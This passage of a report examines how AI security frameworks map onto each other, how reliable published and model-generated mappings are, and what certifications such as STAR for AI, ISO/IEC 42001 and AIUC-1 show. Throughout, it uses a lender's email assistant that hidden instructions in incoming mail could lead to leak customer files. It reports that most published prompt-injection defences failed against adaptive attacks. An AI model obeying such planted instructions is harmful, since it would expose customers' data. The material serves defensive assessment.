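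Financial firms can also work together on what they ask of suppliers. For version 1.2 of the CRI Profile, more than 50 financial institutions worked with major cloud providers on an extension that sets out each side's responsibilities, according to the Cyber Risk Institute's *Financial Sector and Cloud Security Providers Complete Initiative To Enhance Cybersecurity*. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Specific Goals* (2026) gives financial firms' suppliers voluntary cybersecurity goals based on part of the same profile. A small lender could refer to these goals in a contract instead of drafting its own list, though they cover general cybersecurity and not the behaviour of models.

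The lender can also test the supplier's model from the outside. If it sends 200 test emails with hidden instructions and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200, a common approximation for 95% confidence). A more inventive attacker might succeed more often, and the result applies only to the model version tested. The lender therefore needs notice of updates so that it can repeat the test, which would also help close gap 6.

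Where neither documents nor tests are enough, the lender can rely less on the supplier. The gateway works even if the supplier's safeguards fail. The lender could also remove account numbers from text before sending it to the model, so a leak at the supplier would reveal less.

The lender should distinguish in the register between controls it has tested, controls an independent auditor has examined, and controls it knows about only from the supplier. If it counted all three as "met", it could raise its coverage by accepting more of the supplier's claims without checking them.

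### Keeping the mapping current

The lender's mapping can go out of date whenever either document is revised, so every entry needs to state the version of both. The title of a mapping by CIS (2025), for example, names CIS Controls v8.1 and CRI Profile v2.0. About a month after CIS published it, CRI released version 2.1 of the profile. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's *CRI Profile*, the new version added a mapping to DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, but left the diagnostic statements unchanged. Someone who checked the change log could therefore keep using the CIS mapping.

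A minor version of CoSAI's framework adds components, while a minor version of AISVS can also remove requirements or change them materially. OWASP also makes small fixes to AISVS without changing the version number. The lender should therefore save a dated copy of the text it used.

The amount of work depends on what has changed:

- *A renamed entry.* When NIST renamed its overlay project COSIS, no control changed, so the lender only has to add the new name to its register beside the old one. It should still compare the texts, because a changed title can also signal changed content, as with AIS-09 in CSA's matrix.
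- *A reordered list.* In the 2026 Top 10, OWASP moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. The lender's gateway works as before, but a record that says only "number 6" now points to Unbounded Consumption. The lender might also reconsider its risk weights, since many practitioners now rank the danger higher.
- *A new control.* This requires the whole procedure, from deciding whether the control applies to collecting evidence. If a thirteenth requirement joined the lender's list and the lender did not meet it, full coverage would fall from 25% to 23% even though its security had not become worse.

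A framework may also rely on documents that have changed. The CRI and CoSAI AI frameworks both refer to SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that US regulators reportedly replaced in April, a month before CoSAI approved its framework.

Software can find many of these changes if publishers use a machine-readable format. The best known is OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, which NIST developed. *Framework standards & tools*, a community guide to mapping tools, describes it as a format for security controls in JSON or XML. The Secure Controls Framework publishes its catalogue in OSCAL as well as Excel. A program could compare two OSCAL releases, list every requirement whose text had changed, and look up which of the lender's controls link to it. A person would still have to decide whether the new wording changes what the lender has to do.

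The lender would waste time if it updated its controls every time a framework changed. The Secure Controls Framework had releases in April and July 2026, and MITRE updates ATLAS every month. The lender could instead review all its frameworks twice a year, and sooner only if a law changes, an incident reveals a gap, or someone gives the assistant a new tool.

### Evidence from practice

There is little evidence on how well this procedure works in real organisations. Dhiman acknowledges that his version is conceptual and that nobody has validated it in field studies. He proposes applying it to real systems and measuring how many duplicate controls it removes and how many gaps it finds, compared with running a separate programme for each framework. The results of that test would be more useful than another taxonomy.

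The closest thing to a case study comes from financial firms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense worked with Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and an industry threat-sharing group to link the CRI Profile to the attack techniques in ATT&CK, producing 2,100 mappings. *The CRI Profile Mapping Scope*, published by the Center, explains that they left out management elements such as policies and procedures to focus on technical and operational capabilities that correspond to attacks. The project shows that large banks can map a shared set of controls in detail and record what they excluded. It doesn't show that their security improved, and a mid-sized lender has far fewer people for such work.

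The savings supporters promise are also mostly forecasts. When a coalition of industry groups launched the first version of the financial profile, it hoped to reduce banks' compliance workload by 49% to 73%, depending on their size, according to Manatt's *FSSCC Launches Cybersecurity Profile v1.0*. The lender could produce better evidence about itself by recording the hours it spends on its first mapping and on each update, and by counting the gaps that testers find and the mapping missed.

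## How reliable published and automated mappings are

The lender could save weeks of work by starting from published mappings, but only if most of their links are right. Few publishers measure how many are. But anyone can check a link by reading the two texts it connects, and some published links turn out to be wrong.

### OWASP's crosswalk

The crosswalk OWASP released on 1 September 2026 links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. The April 2026 version covered 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks, according to *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, the project's introduction for users. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's GenAI Data Security Initiative, created the crosswalk and runs the project.

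Each file in the crosswalk covers one framework and lists the controls that address each vulnerability. Each link is therefore a claim that a control helps against a vulnerability, which is the "mitigates" relation.

The project also has a web app that offers to score a company's coverage in 60 seconds, based on the frameworks the company selects. The lender could select ISO/IEC 27001 and get a score even though its controls don't protect its search index. The app can show where to look for controls, but not whether the lender has them.

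The table judges three links from the April version.

| Link | What the linked text asks for | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agentic risks to Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People can effectively oversee a high-risk system, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and stop it | Good for some risks, weak for others |
| All ten agentic risks to control A.5.2 in ISO/IEC 42001 | A process for assessing how an AI system could affect people and society | Useful preparation, but it reduces no risk by itself |
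| A policy on agents' autonomy to GOVERN 1.7 in NIST's AI RMF | Procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely | Mostly the wrong subject |

Article 14 matches Human-Agent Trust Exploitation well, because it addresses people's tendency to trust a system too much. It helps much less with Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, because a supervisor who can stop an agent may not notice that it has accepted a forged message. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and the lender's assistant probably isn't one.

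The link to A.5.2 is loosely accurate, since an impact assessment might reveal any of the ten risks. But because the link is the same for every risk, it doesn't help anyone choose a safeguard. In the supportive style, the assessment would "precede" the controls that address the risks.

The third link is the weakest, because a company could have excellent procedures for retiring old systems but no rule about what its current agents may do on their own. The two subjects overlap in that decommissioning an agent involves switching it off.

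Some references in the April version were out of date or soon would be. One file aligns the agentic risks with Article 52 of the AI Act, which contained the transparency duties in the 2021 draft, but those duties are in Article 50 of the final law. Another file has a compliance checklist for August 2026, and weeks later the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk duties due then. OWASP may have corrected these points by September.

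### How OWASP corrects errors

OWASP's *Security Policy* for the crosswalk treats an incorrect mapping as a security issue, for example a false statement that a control satisfies an article of the AI Act. The maintainers aim to acknowledge a report within five business days and, if they confirm the error, to publish a fix or a warning within 30 days.

The maintainers ask people to report such errors privately, so other users may keep relying on a wrong mapping until the fix appears. In April the project had published no security advisories, which could mean that it had few errors, that few readers had checked, or that the maintainers had corrected mistakes through ordinary edits. The project's automatic checks cover sections, links and counts, so they could miss a reference to a real control on the wrong subject.

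### The mappings of CSA and CoSAI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) grades links from its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) as full, partial or no alignment in *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) and *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1* (2025). The second covers NIST's profile for generative AI. CSA adds guidance or addendums to some links. It opened both drafts to public review, which ended in June and July 2025.

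These grades are much more useful than two columns of identifiers. But "partial" covers both a control that is too narrow and one that only overlaps, so the lender would need the addendum to learn what was missing. Both drafts also predate version 1.1 of the matrix, so their links to renumbered entries such as AIS-09 could now mislead readers.

CoSAI (2025) describes its Risk Map's links to other frameworks as a "best-effort" first attempt and states that those frameworks' maintainers have not endorsed them. The links cover 15 risks and eight controls. An empty field can mean that CoSAI was uncertain or that it found no clear match.

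The links to attacks are fairly reliable. For example, CoSAI links its Prompt Injection risk to the ATLAS technique for prompt injection. The links to NIST's AI RMF are much less reliable. CoSAI links its control on application access management to MEASURE 2.11 and GOVERN 6.1, citing "Access controls and authentication" as the reason. But MEASURE 2.11 is about evaluating fairness and bias, and GOVERN 6.1 is about policies for third-party risks. If the lender trusted the first link, it could wrongly cite its login restrictions as evidence that it evaluates its assistant for bias.

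CoSAI's key to the abbreviations may explain part of the problem, because it defines MS as "Manage", while NIST uses it for Measure. But reading MS as Manage doesn't make the link valid, because MANAGE 2 has only four subcategories, so there is no MANAGE 2.11.

CoSAI's *Adding and Using Frameworks*, a guide for contributors, has errors in its examples. It lists SC-8 and SI-7 under the AI RMF, although they belong to SP 800-53 and CoSAI's own methodology document excludes them for that reason. It also puts a supply chain risk under LLM05, which was Improper Output Handling in the 2025 list. These are only illustrations, but contributors are likely to copy them. The guide's validation rules check that a framework's name is on CoSAI's list and that entries are correctly formatted, but not that an entry fits the control.

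The guide also lists seven personas, a finer division than the original Model Creator and Model Consumer. It links six of them to roles in ISO/IEC 22989, the AI terminology standard, and maps both application developers and end users to "AI Customer". Anyone who used that role to map the personas to another framework would lose the distinction between the lender, which built the assistant, and its loan officers, who use it.

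CoSAI records which version of each document it used. Its *Frameworks* names the 2025 edition of OWASP's list, so readers can tell which entry a number such as LLM10 refers to.

Publishers could also mark individual links that they have not checked. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, includes a crosswalk to 17 frameworks and labels its ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers "unverified" because the standard is behind a paywall and only secondary summaries were available. The lender owns a copy of that standard, so it would know which column to check.

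### A mapping made to find gaps

OWASP used another crosswalk to find what a framework lacks. Its *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, maps in both directions between the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Users of AIUC-1 can see which agentic risks its requirements cover, and users of the OWASP list can find related requirements.

The crosswalk identifies eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. They concern mainly:

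- agents' identities
- containment while an agent is running
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- attestation in the supply chain, meaning proof of where components come from
- controls on schemas, which define the format of the data that agents and tools exchange

When the goal is to find gaps, a missing link is the useful result, provided that the mappers searched properly. The method can only find gaps relative to OWASP's list, so it misses any danger that neither document covers. An AIUC-1 requirement with no match in OWASP's list may still be needed, because AIUC-1 covers safety and reliability as well as security.

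### How often people agree

If two experts often disagree about whether one control matches another, a published link is partly one person's opinion. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) gives the example of a set in which 60% of controls belong to one category. A program that always chose that category would be right 60% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

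Almost no published evidence shows how well experts agree when they map AI security controls, so the closest comparisons come from similar tasks. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of life sciences regulations as agreeing, diverging or silent. They gave the same label in about 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. Agreement was almost perfect on "silent" (0.98) but lower on the other two labels (about 0.8). Neither had formal credentials in regulatory affairs, and the researchers gave them different instructions to test whether the labels depended on how the task was framed.

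Agreement was lower in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), a study of attack reports. Two security researchers judged whether 147 attack patterns had been linked to the right ATT&CK technique, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. They would probably have agreed less often if each had chosen techniques from the whole catalogue instead of checking existing links.

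The lender's task differs somewhat from both of these. Deciding that a framework has nothing on email recipients is similar to assigning the "silent" label, which is easy. It is harder to decide whether the gateway fully meets a loosely worded objective.

Health care has a stricter routine for mapping medical codes. SNOMED International, which maintains a clinical vocabulary, describes a method in which at least two people map each code independently. They accept a mapping only if they chose the same targets and relationship types. Otherwise, they settle it in a workshop or ask an expert to decide. CoSAI's published method has no such step. The lender could realistically add this check for the dozen or so links that matter most.

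### Text similarity

The least compute-intensive way to automate mapping is to have a program turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and link texts whose lists are close enough. Farinha (2026), in *AppSec Core*, applied this method to 31 security sources, ten of them about AI systems or agents. The program produced 18,673 links between these sources and AppSec Core, Farinha's own catalogue of security work.

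Farinha also built a second set of links using rules written for each source, then personally reviewed them. In a check of 30 links from each set, Farinha judged 63% of the similarity links wrong, against 17% of the reviewed ones. The samples were small, so the true error rates could be from about 44% to 80% for the similarity links and from 6% to 35% for the reviewed ones. Farinha made both the catalogue and the reviewed links, so an outside judge might have been harsher on the reviewed set.

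The study also withdraws figures from earlier papers on AppSec Core, which had reported that the similarity links agreed with published reference mappings for 100% of items in one comparison and 97.46% in another. Those papers counted an item as agreeing if any of its links fell into the same subject area as any link of the item it was paired with. Almost any pair would pass this test, because there are only ten areas and each item's links covered about half of them. Two random picks of five areas out of ten share at least one area in 251 of 252 cases.

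When Farinha shuffled the pairs, agreement was still 98.2% and 97.3%. On a stricter measure, which required both items to have the same best match, the similarity links agreed in only 19.7% and 10.0% of pairs. If a software vendor tells the lender that its mappings are "97% accurate", the lender should ask how random links would have scored on the same measure.

The reviewed links did better on a similar test. NIST publishes references from its framework for secure software development to other documents, and Farinha checked whether both ends of each reference led to the same objective in AppSec Core. The two ends had the same main objective in 42.8% of 138 pairs, compared with 8.7% expected by chance, estimated by shuffling. Farinha had already corrected some of the links using an earlier run of this test.

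For five of the AI sources, Farinha first used similarity alone. This method found a link for 267 of 404 items (66.1%), short of Farinha's 70% target.

### Language models

Voicu's test is the most relevant to AI controls, though it is small. A language model sorted 20 controls from CSA's matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by what they do, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. Voicu then ran five checks.

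| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model agree with a human expert? | κ = 0.847 |
| Does it use only categories that exist? | No violations of 82 rules |
| Does it agree with a mapping chained through the CIS Controls? | 7 of 11 controls, κ = 0.463 |
| Can it tell apart controls with similar words but different functions? | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Does its answer survive a rewording of the control? | 79% of cases |

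The first result looks excellent, but one expert and 20 controls are weak evidence for Voicu's conclusion that the mappings are trustworthy in aggregate. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 for four raters, but three of them were runs of the same model, so this figure partly measures that model's consistency between runs.

The fourth result is more worrying. The model often confused controls that assess a threat with controls that resist it. The lender would face the same problem with "alert staff when the assistant emails an unapproved address" and "block the assistant's emails to unapproved addresses". The wording is similar, but the first control alerts staff only after the bank statements have been sent. The model also only had to sort each control by function, whereas to judge whether the gateway meets a requirement, it would have to compare everything the two texts require.

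Model size also matters on a related task. *ReCon* (2026) ran eight open-weight models on ordinary processors and compared their judgements of compliance with 93 security controls against a consensus of human experts. Smaller models used less computing power but agreed less with the experts than larger models such as Granite4.1:8B did. Today's strongest models would probably do better still, but testing them would require reliable answers for comparison.

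*AspisAI* (2026) proposes that a language model suggest links between standards and a fixed program accept or reject them. The program always makes the same decision on the same suggestion, which helps an auditor repeat the assessment. That decision can still be wrong, however, because in Voicu's test the model broke none of the structural rules but failed to distinguish most of the similar pairs.

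Chained mappings are also an unreliable reference. Voicu attributes the four disagreements with the chained mapping to the crosswalks interpreting the same control differently. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), on linking known software flaws to attack techniques, compared expert mappings with mappings derived by chaining three catalogues. The researchers trained their program only on the expert mappings and kept the chained ones as a weak signal.

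The lender can still let a model write the first draft, because the model's errors are not equally serious. If the model misses a valid link, the lender may do some work twice, but if it wrongly marks a control as meeting a requirement, the lender stops looking for the gap. A person should therefore read every link that would mark a requirement as met, and can leave most of the others until later.

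### Aligning the frameworks themselves

The quality of mappings would matter less if the frameworks were more alike. On 21 April 2026, representatives of several publishers met in Arlington, Virginia, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The founders were OWASP, NIST, CSA, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security, the training organisation SANS Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. According to SANS Institute, they plan to share their roadmaps, agree on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk", and set rules for membership, without adding committees.

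MOSAIC's members describe it differently. SANS calls it a "collective collaboration", while Van der Veer (2026), in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, told OWASP's board that it was "not a collective" but a coordination platform. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) announced that working groups would start immediately and that MOSAIC would publish best practices. Members might find these working groups hard to distinguish from committees. If the best practices became a separate document, the lender would have one more framework to compare.

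There is also some rivalry over who leads the coordination. Van der Veer asked the board to speed up approval of the project because he didn't want other organisations to start alternative repositories.

MOSAIC has produced little so far. By June it had a website and a public repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, with a list of members and a roadmap but no numbered release. Its most concrete result is the beta taxonomy on OpenCRE, which the AI Exchange introduced when the group formed. Van der Veer said that at worst the group would end up with a map of existing initiatives and a few issues to align, such as terminology. Even that would help the lender, which now has to find out what each publisher means by "control".

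### Is one framework better than many?

The argument for aligning frameworks is that having many of them causes confusion and costs money. OWASP argues that teams struggle to decide what to follow, combine incompatible approaches, or give up and "rely on hope". Mappings also take work to maintain. OWASP's crosswalk covers 51 vulnerabilities and 25 frameworks, which gives up to 1,275 combinations to check. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 200 hours, and some of the frameworks change every few months.

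The evidence that fragmentation causes harm is weaker. SANS claims that it leads to "real incidents", and cites its own survey, in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their teams' skills, which is a different problem from having too many frameworks. The Center for Internet Security states that recommendations often conflict, but neither organisation's announcement gives an example of two requirements that a company could not meet together. Most of the trouble may come from duplication and inconsistent terms.

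The argument for having several frameworks is that separate groups notice different dangers, and comparing their frameworks can reveal gaps. When CoSAI compared its Risk Map with OWASP's 2025 list, it found that the map had no risk matching Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, the entry that covers the lender's search index. OWASP found eight possible gaps when it compared its own work with AIUC-1.

Consulting another framework has limited benefit because it mostly repeats what others cover. In Farinha's study, 61 of the catalogue's 75 objectives appeared in at least three of 20 technical sources, and only six appeared in exactly one. However, Farinha derived the catalogue from an earlier manual, so the count could miss a danger that only one source mentions. Frameworks that share contributors, as the AI Exchange and the European draft do, are also less likely to catch each other's omissions.

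MOSAIC can reduce most of the work of mapping without merging the threat lists. Shared definitions, stable identifiers and a common way of describing links would make mappings easier to produce and check. Van der Veer's best case, in which the organisations achieve "one voice", is riskier if they also agree on a single list of threats. If CoSAI and OWASP had settled on CoSAI's risks in 2025, the lender could have followed the agreed list and never considered its search index.

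## What conformity shows about security

A lender could map its controls perfectly to a framework, meet every requirement and still leak customer files. Conformity is evidence about security, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the assessor examined, who chose the assessor, and what has changed since the assessment.

### Four claims about one control

The lender can make four separate claims about its mail gateway:

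- *It exists on paper.* The lender's policy allows the assistant to email only approved addresses.
- *It is in place.* The gateway is running and the rule is switched on.
- *It works as intended.* The gateway blocks messages to other addresses, even when an attacker has deceived the assistant.
- *It reduces harm.* Customers lose less data than they would without it.

The policy document supports the first claim, the configuration file supports the second, and a test message to a forbidden address supports the third. The fourth requires comparing losses with and without the gateway. Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, an engineer might have turned the rule off to fix a fault and forgotten to turn it back on. Or the gateway might pass every test but reduce harm very little, because fraudsters have started taking over customers' mailboxes, which have approved addresses.

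| Form of assurance | Strongest claim it supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The control exists on paper | Nobody outside checks the answers |
| Management-system certificate | The organisation's processes are in place | The auditor looks at samples, and mostly at processes |
| SOC 2 Type I report | The control is in place on one date | It doesn't cover operation over time |
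| SOC 2 Type II report | The control worked as described over a past period | The company writes the description |
| Attack tests | The control works against the attacks tried | Real attackers may try others |
| Loss data with a fair comparison group | The control reduces harm | Such data hardly exist for AI |

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) runs STAR for AI, an assurance programme with a public registry. For Level 1, a company fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix. The current version has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review. According to CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, Level 1 involves no third-party audit, although a company can earn an extra badge if CSA's Valid-AI-ted software approves its answers.

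CSA first built this software for its older cloud questionnaire because self-assessments varied in quality, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025). CSA members could submit as often as they liked, so a company with a poor score could improve its wording and try again without changing its systems.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists three components of Level 2 at its launch in November 2025: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor examined the management system, but the company answered the questions about AI controls itself, and software graded its answers. CSA now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment and also lets companies reach it by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. That route would suit the lender, whose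 controls already follow ISO/IEC 27001. A buyer who sees a Level 2 badge should ask which route the company took and whether a person tested the AI controls.

Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026) reports that Andesite became only the third in late January.

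### ISO/IEC 42001 and HITRUST

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 has more layers of checking. An accreditation body assesses the certifiers, and ISO (2025) has published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on their competence and impartiality. Accounting firms are entering this market. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that Aprio gained accreditation in July 2026. Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted their certificates in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry when it launched STAR for AI.

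HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying security in health care, offers an AI security certification as an add-on to its general assessments. The certification has up to 44 AI requirements, depending on the system. An outside assessor tests whether the system meets them, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing the certificate. This review makes it harder for a lenient assessor to pass a client unnoticed.

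### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas, according to the security executive Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says that auditors examine production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent has to withstand thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

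Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification helped ElevenLabs insure its voice agents. KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have a certified AI product. BlackLine, whose agents work on company finances, followed in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

The scheme is also gaining institutional support. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) began letting certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its STAR registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). CSA contributes to AIUC-1, so a STAR listing and the mark are not independent endorsements. In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an AI assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification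 combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### Who pays, and how often

| Scheme | Who examines the company | Who pays | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The company itself, with optional grading by software | The company; grading was free for CSA members in the cloud version | When the company submits new answers |
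| STAR for AI Level 2 | Depends on the route | The company | Depends on the underlying certificate or report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | The company | Every three years, with annual audits in between |
| HITRUST's AI certification | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | The company | Every one or two years, depending on the general assessment |
| AIUC-1 | An auditor accredited by AIUC, and AIUC's own testers | The company | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |

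In all of these schemes, the company being assessed is the assessor's customer. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It recommends compulsory liability insurance because insurers would be risking their own money.

AIUC makes a similar case for its own model, telling Fortune (2025) that insurers had driven improvements in fire safety, electrical appliances and cars. But AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money, because they would bear losses on the agents they insure.

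That incentive applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only as far as AIUC bears the losses itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes the insurance as a separate product that companies may buy after certification. If a certified company buys no policy, AIUC loses only reputation when the agent fails. According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's staff also help companies find their gaps before the audit. AIUC therefore later tests agents it has helped to prepare.

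### Does the framework name the right controls?

Conformity with a framework establishes a system's security only if the framework specifies the right controls, the assessor can detect when they are missing, the system does not change after the assessment, and the controls stop real attacks.

The best test of the first premise comes from outside AI. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three US security standards, which cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They looked for weaknesses that would remain if an organisation did exactly what the text required, and found 148. Four compliance experts then checked 49 of these. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three.

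The experts accepted 94% of the concerns they reviewed, but the share for all 148 may differ because the researchers prioritised the most serious ones for review. The study shows that full conformity doesn't guarantee security, though it didn't measure how often the weaknesses led to a breach. Recurring problems included unclear responsibilities and poorly defined time limits, such as the open-ended schedule for replacing credentials in OWASP's AISVS.

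All four experts had seen auditors use standards line by line, even though NIST has long insisted that its guidance is not a checklist. This weakens the defence that nobody should read a standard so literally. A better defence is that publishers can correct their texts. According to Stevens's *Compliance Cautions* slides, the payment card council changed its standard in response to the findings, while the US tax authority ignored the researchers' calls and emails.

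The premise is weaker for AI agents than for card payments. Under CSA's matrix, the lender could pass the checks on agents' tools and boundaries even with its gateway switched off. A framework that doesn't name every necessary control can still be useful, as long as it covers the common attacks and the organisation adds the controls its own system needs.

### Can the assessor detect what is missing?

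In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the compliance start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). Delve denied this, saying that independent auditors issue the final reports and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates (IANS Research, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026).

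The blog Cyber Matters reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were almost identical, down to the same grammatical errors, and that all 259 Type II reports recorded no security incidents. Whether the second figure is close to miraculous, as the blog suggests, depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company independently had a 1% chance of one during the audit period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. At 2%, it would be about 0.5%. The near-identical text is more suspicious, though templates could explain some of it. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have had reports that were evidence only that controls existed on paper.

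Huang and colleagues point out that honest assessors can also disagree when a method has no fixed scoring rules. An assessor may also examine a different system from the one the buyer will use. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the agent they will use.

Direct tests are the best support for this premise, because an agent can't pass them with good paperwork. Suppose an agent obeys one hostile prompt in 1,000. The probability that a test of 2,000 independent prompts would reveal at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The test would almost certainly reveal a missing filter. But the calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real attacks, and a vendor that knows the prompts in advance can prepare its agent for them.

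### Does the system stay as assessed?

Auditors certified the US retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, and it suffered a huge data breach that November. Stevens and colleagues cite this case and earlier research showing that many organisations work on compliance only before an audit and then neglect it. Verizon (2020) found that only 27.9% of organisations maintained full compliance with the same standard. That figure measures conformity, not harm, but it shows that a certificate can describe a state most organisations don't maintain.

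An AI agent can change even if its owner does nothing. Suppose an auditor examines the lender's assistant on 1 March, and the supplier updates the language model on 8 March. The lender's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid because it covers the management system, and the next auditor will ask whether the lender followed its own process for changes. An AIUC-1 certificate could also still be within its 12 months, although its tests were run on the old model.

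The update affects the lender's claims differently:

| Safeguard | In place after the update? | Does the old test still show that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway rule | Yes | Yes, because the gateway doesn't depend on the model |
| Filter that scans incoming email with separate software | Yes | Partly: it blocks the same emails, but the new model may react differently to those it misses |
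| The model's own refusal to obey hidden instructions | Unknown | No |
| Limits on which files the service account can open | Yes | Yes, unless someone changed the account as well |

The lender therefore has to repeat only the tests that depended on the model. It can rely more on safeguards outside the model because evidence about them stays valid for longer. A buyer of the assistant would need to know which model version the auditor tested before relying on the certificate.

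The new model would run for about 12 weeks before AIUC examined it with quarterly tests, or 51 weeks with an annual audit alone. If the supplier updated the model every month, quarterly tests would miss two versions out of three. The lender could close most of this gap by testing each update itself, if its contract let it stay on the old version during testing.

### Do the controls stop real attacks?

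SolarWinds, a US software company, held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations while attackers were inside its systems. The attackers had tampered with the process that built its Orion network management software, so customers who installed official, validly signed updates in 2020 also installed a backdoor. Up to 18,000 customers received the updates, and the attackers then broke into a much smaller number of them, including US government agencies.

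The case shows that a company can hold attestations and still be seriously compromised. It doesn't show that the attestations were false, or that SolarWinds would have been just as vulnerable without the controls behind them. Attestations also cover only the services and sites they name, so a customer would have had to check whether SolarWinds' attestations included the systems that built Orion. Signing worked as intended but didn't prevent harm, because the signature correctly showed only that the update came from SolarWinds.

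LiteLLM, which makes software that connects developers to more than 100 AI models, had a similar problem in March 2026. It advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed's account of the incident notes that TechCrunch had linked Delve to LiteLLM's earlier certification. Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's package, which stole passwords and keys and were available for about 40 minutes. No yearly audit or quarterly test could have caught them in that time, but an audit could have found the older weaknesses that LiteLLM later blamed for the spread of the attack. One was that its release process automatically used the latest version of a security scanner, which attackers had compromised.

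The evidence on recommended defences against prompt injection is discouraging. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported testing 12 published defences, including filters and special prompts, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Participants in public contests in 2025 and 2026 also found successful injections against every model entered, though results varied widely between models.

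These results weaken the evidence from an audit that only confirms a filter exists or tests it with a fixed list of old attacks. Filters are still useful, because the researchers had time, skill and many attempts, while a fraudster who sends the same email to 1,000 companies may give up on any company that blocks it. Designs that restrict which actions untrusted text can trigger have held up better in tests, though agents using them completed somewhat fewer tasks. The lender's gateway is one of these designs, so the fourth premise is more plausible for it than for the filter.

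### Do certified companies have fewer losses?

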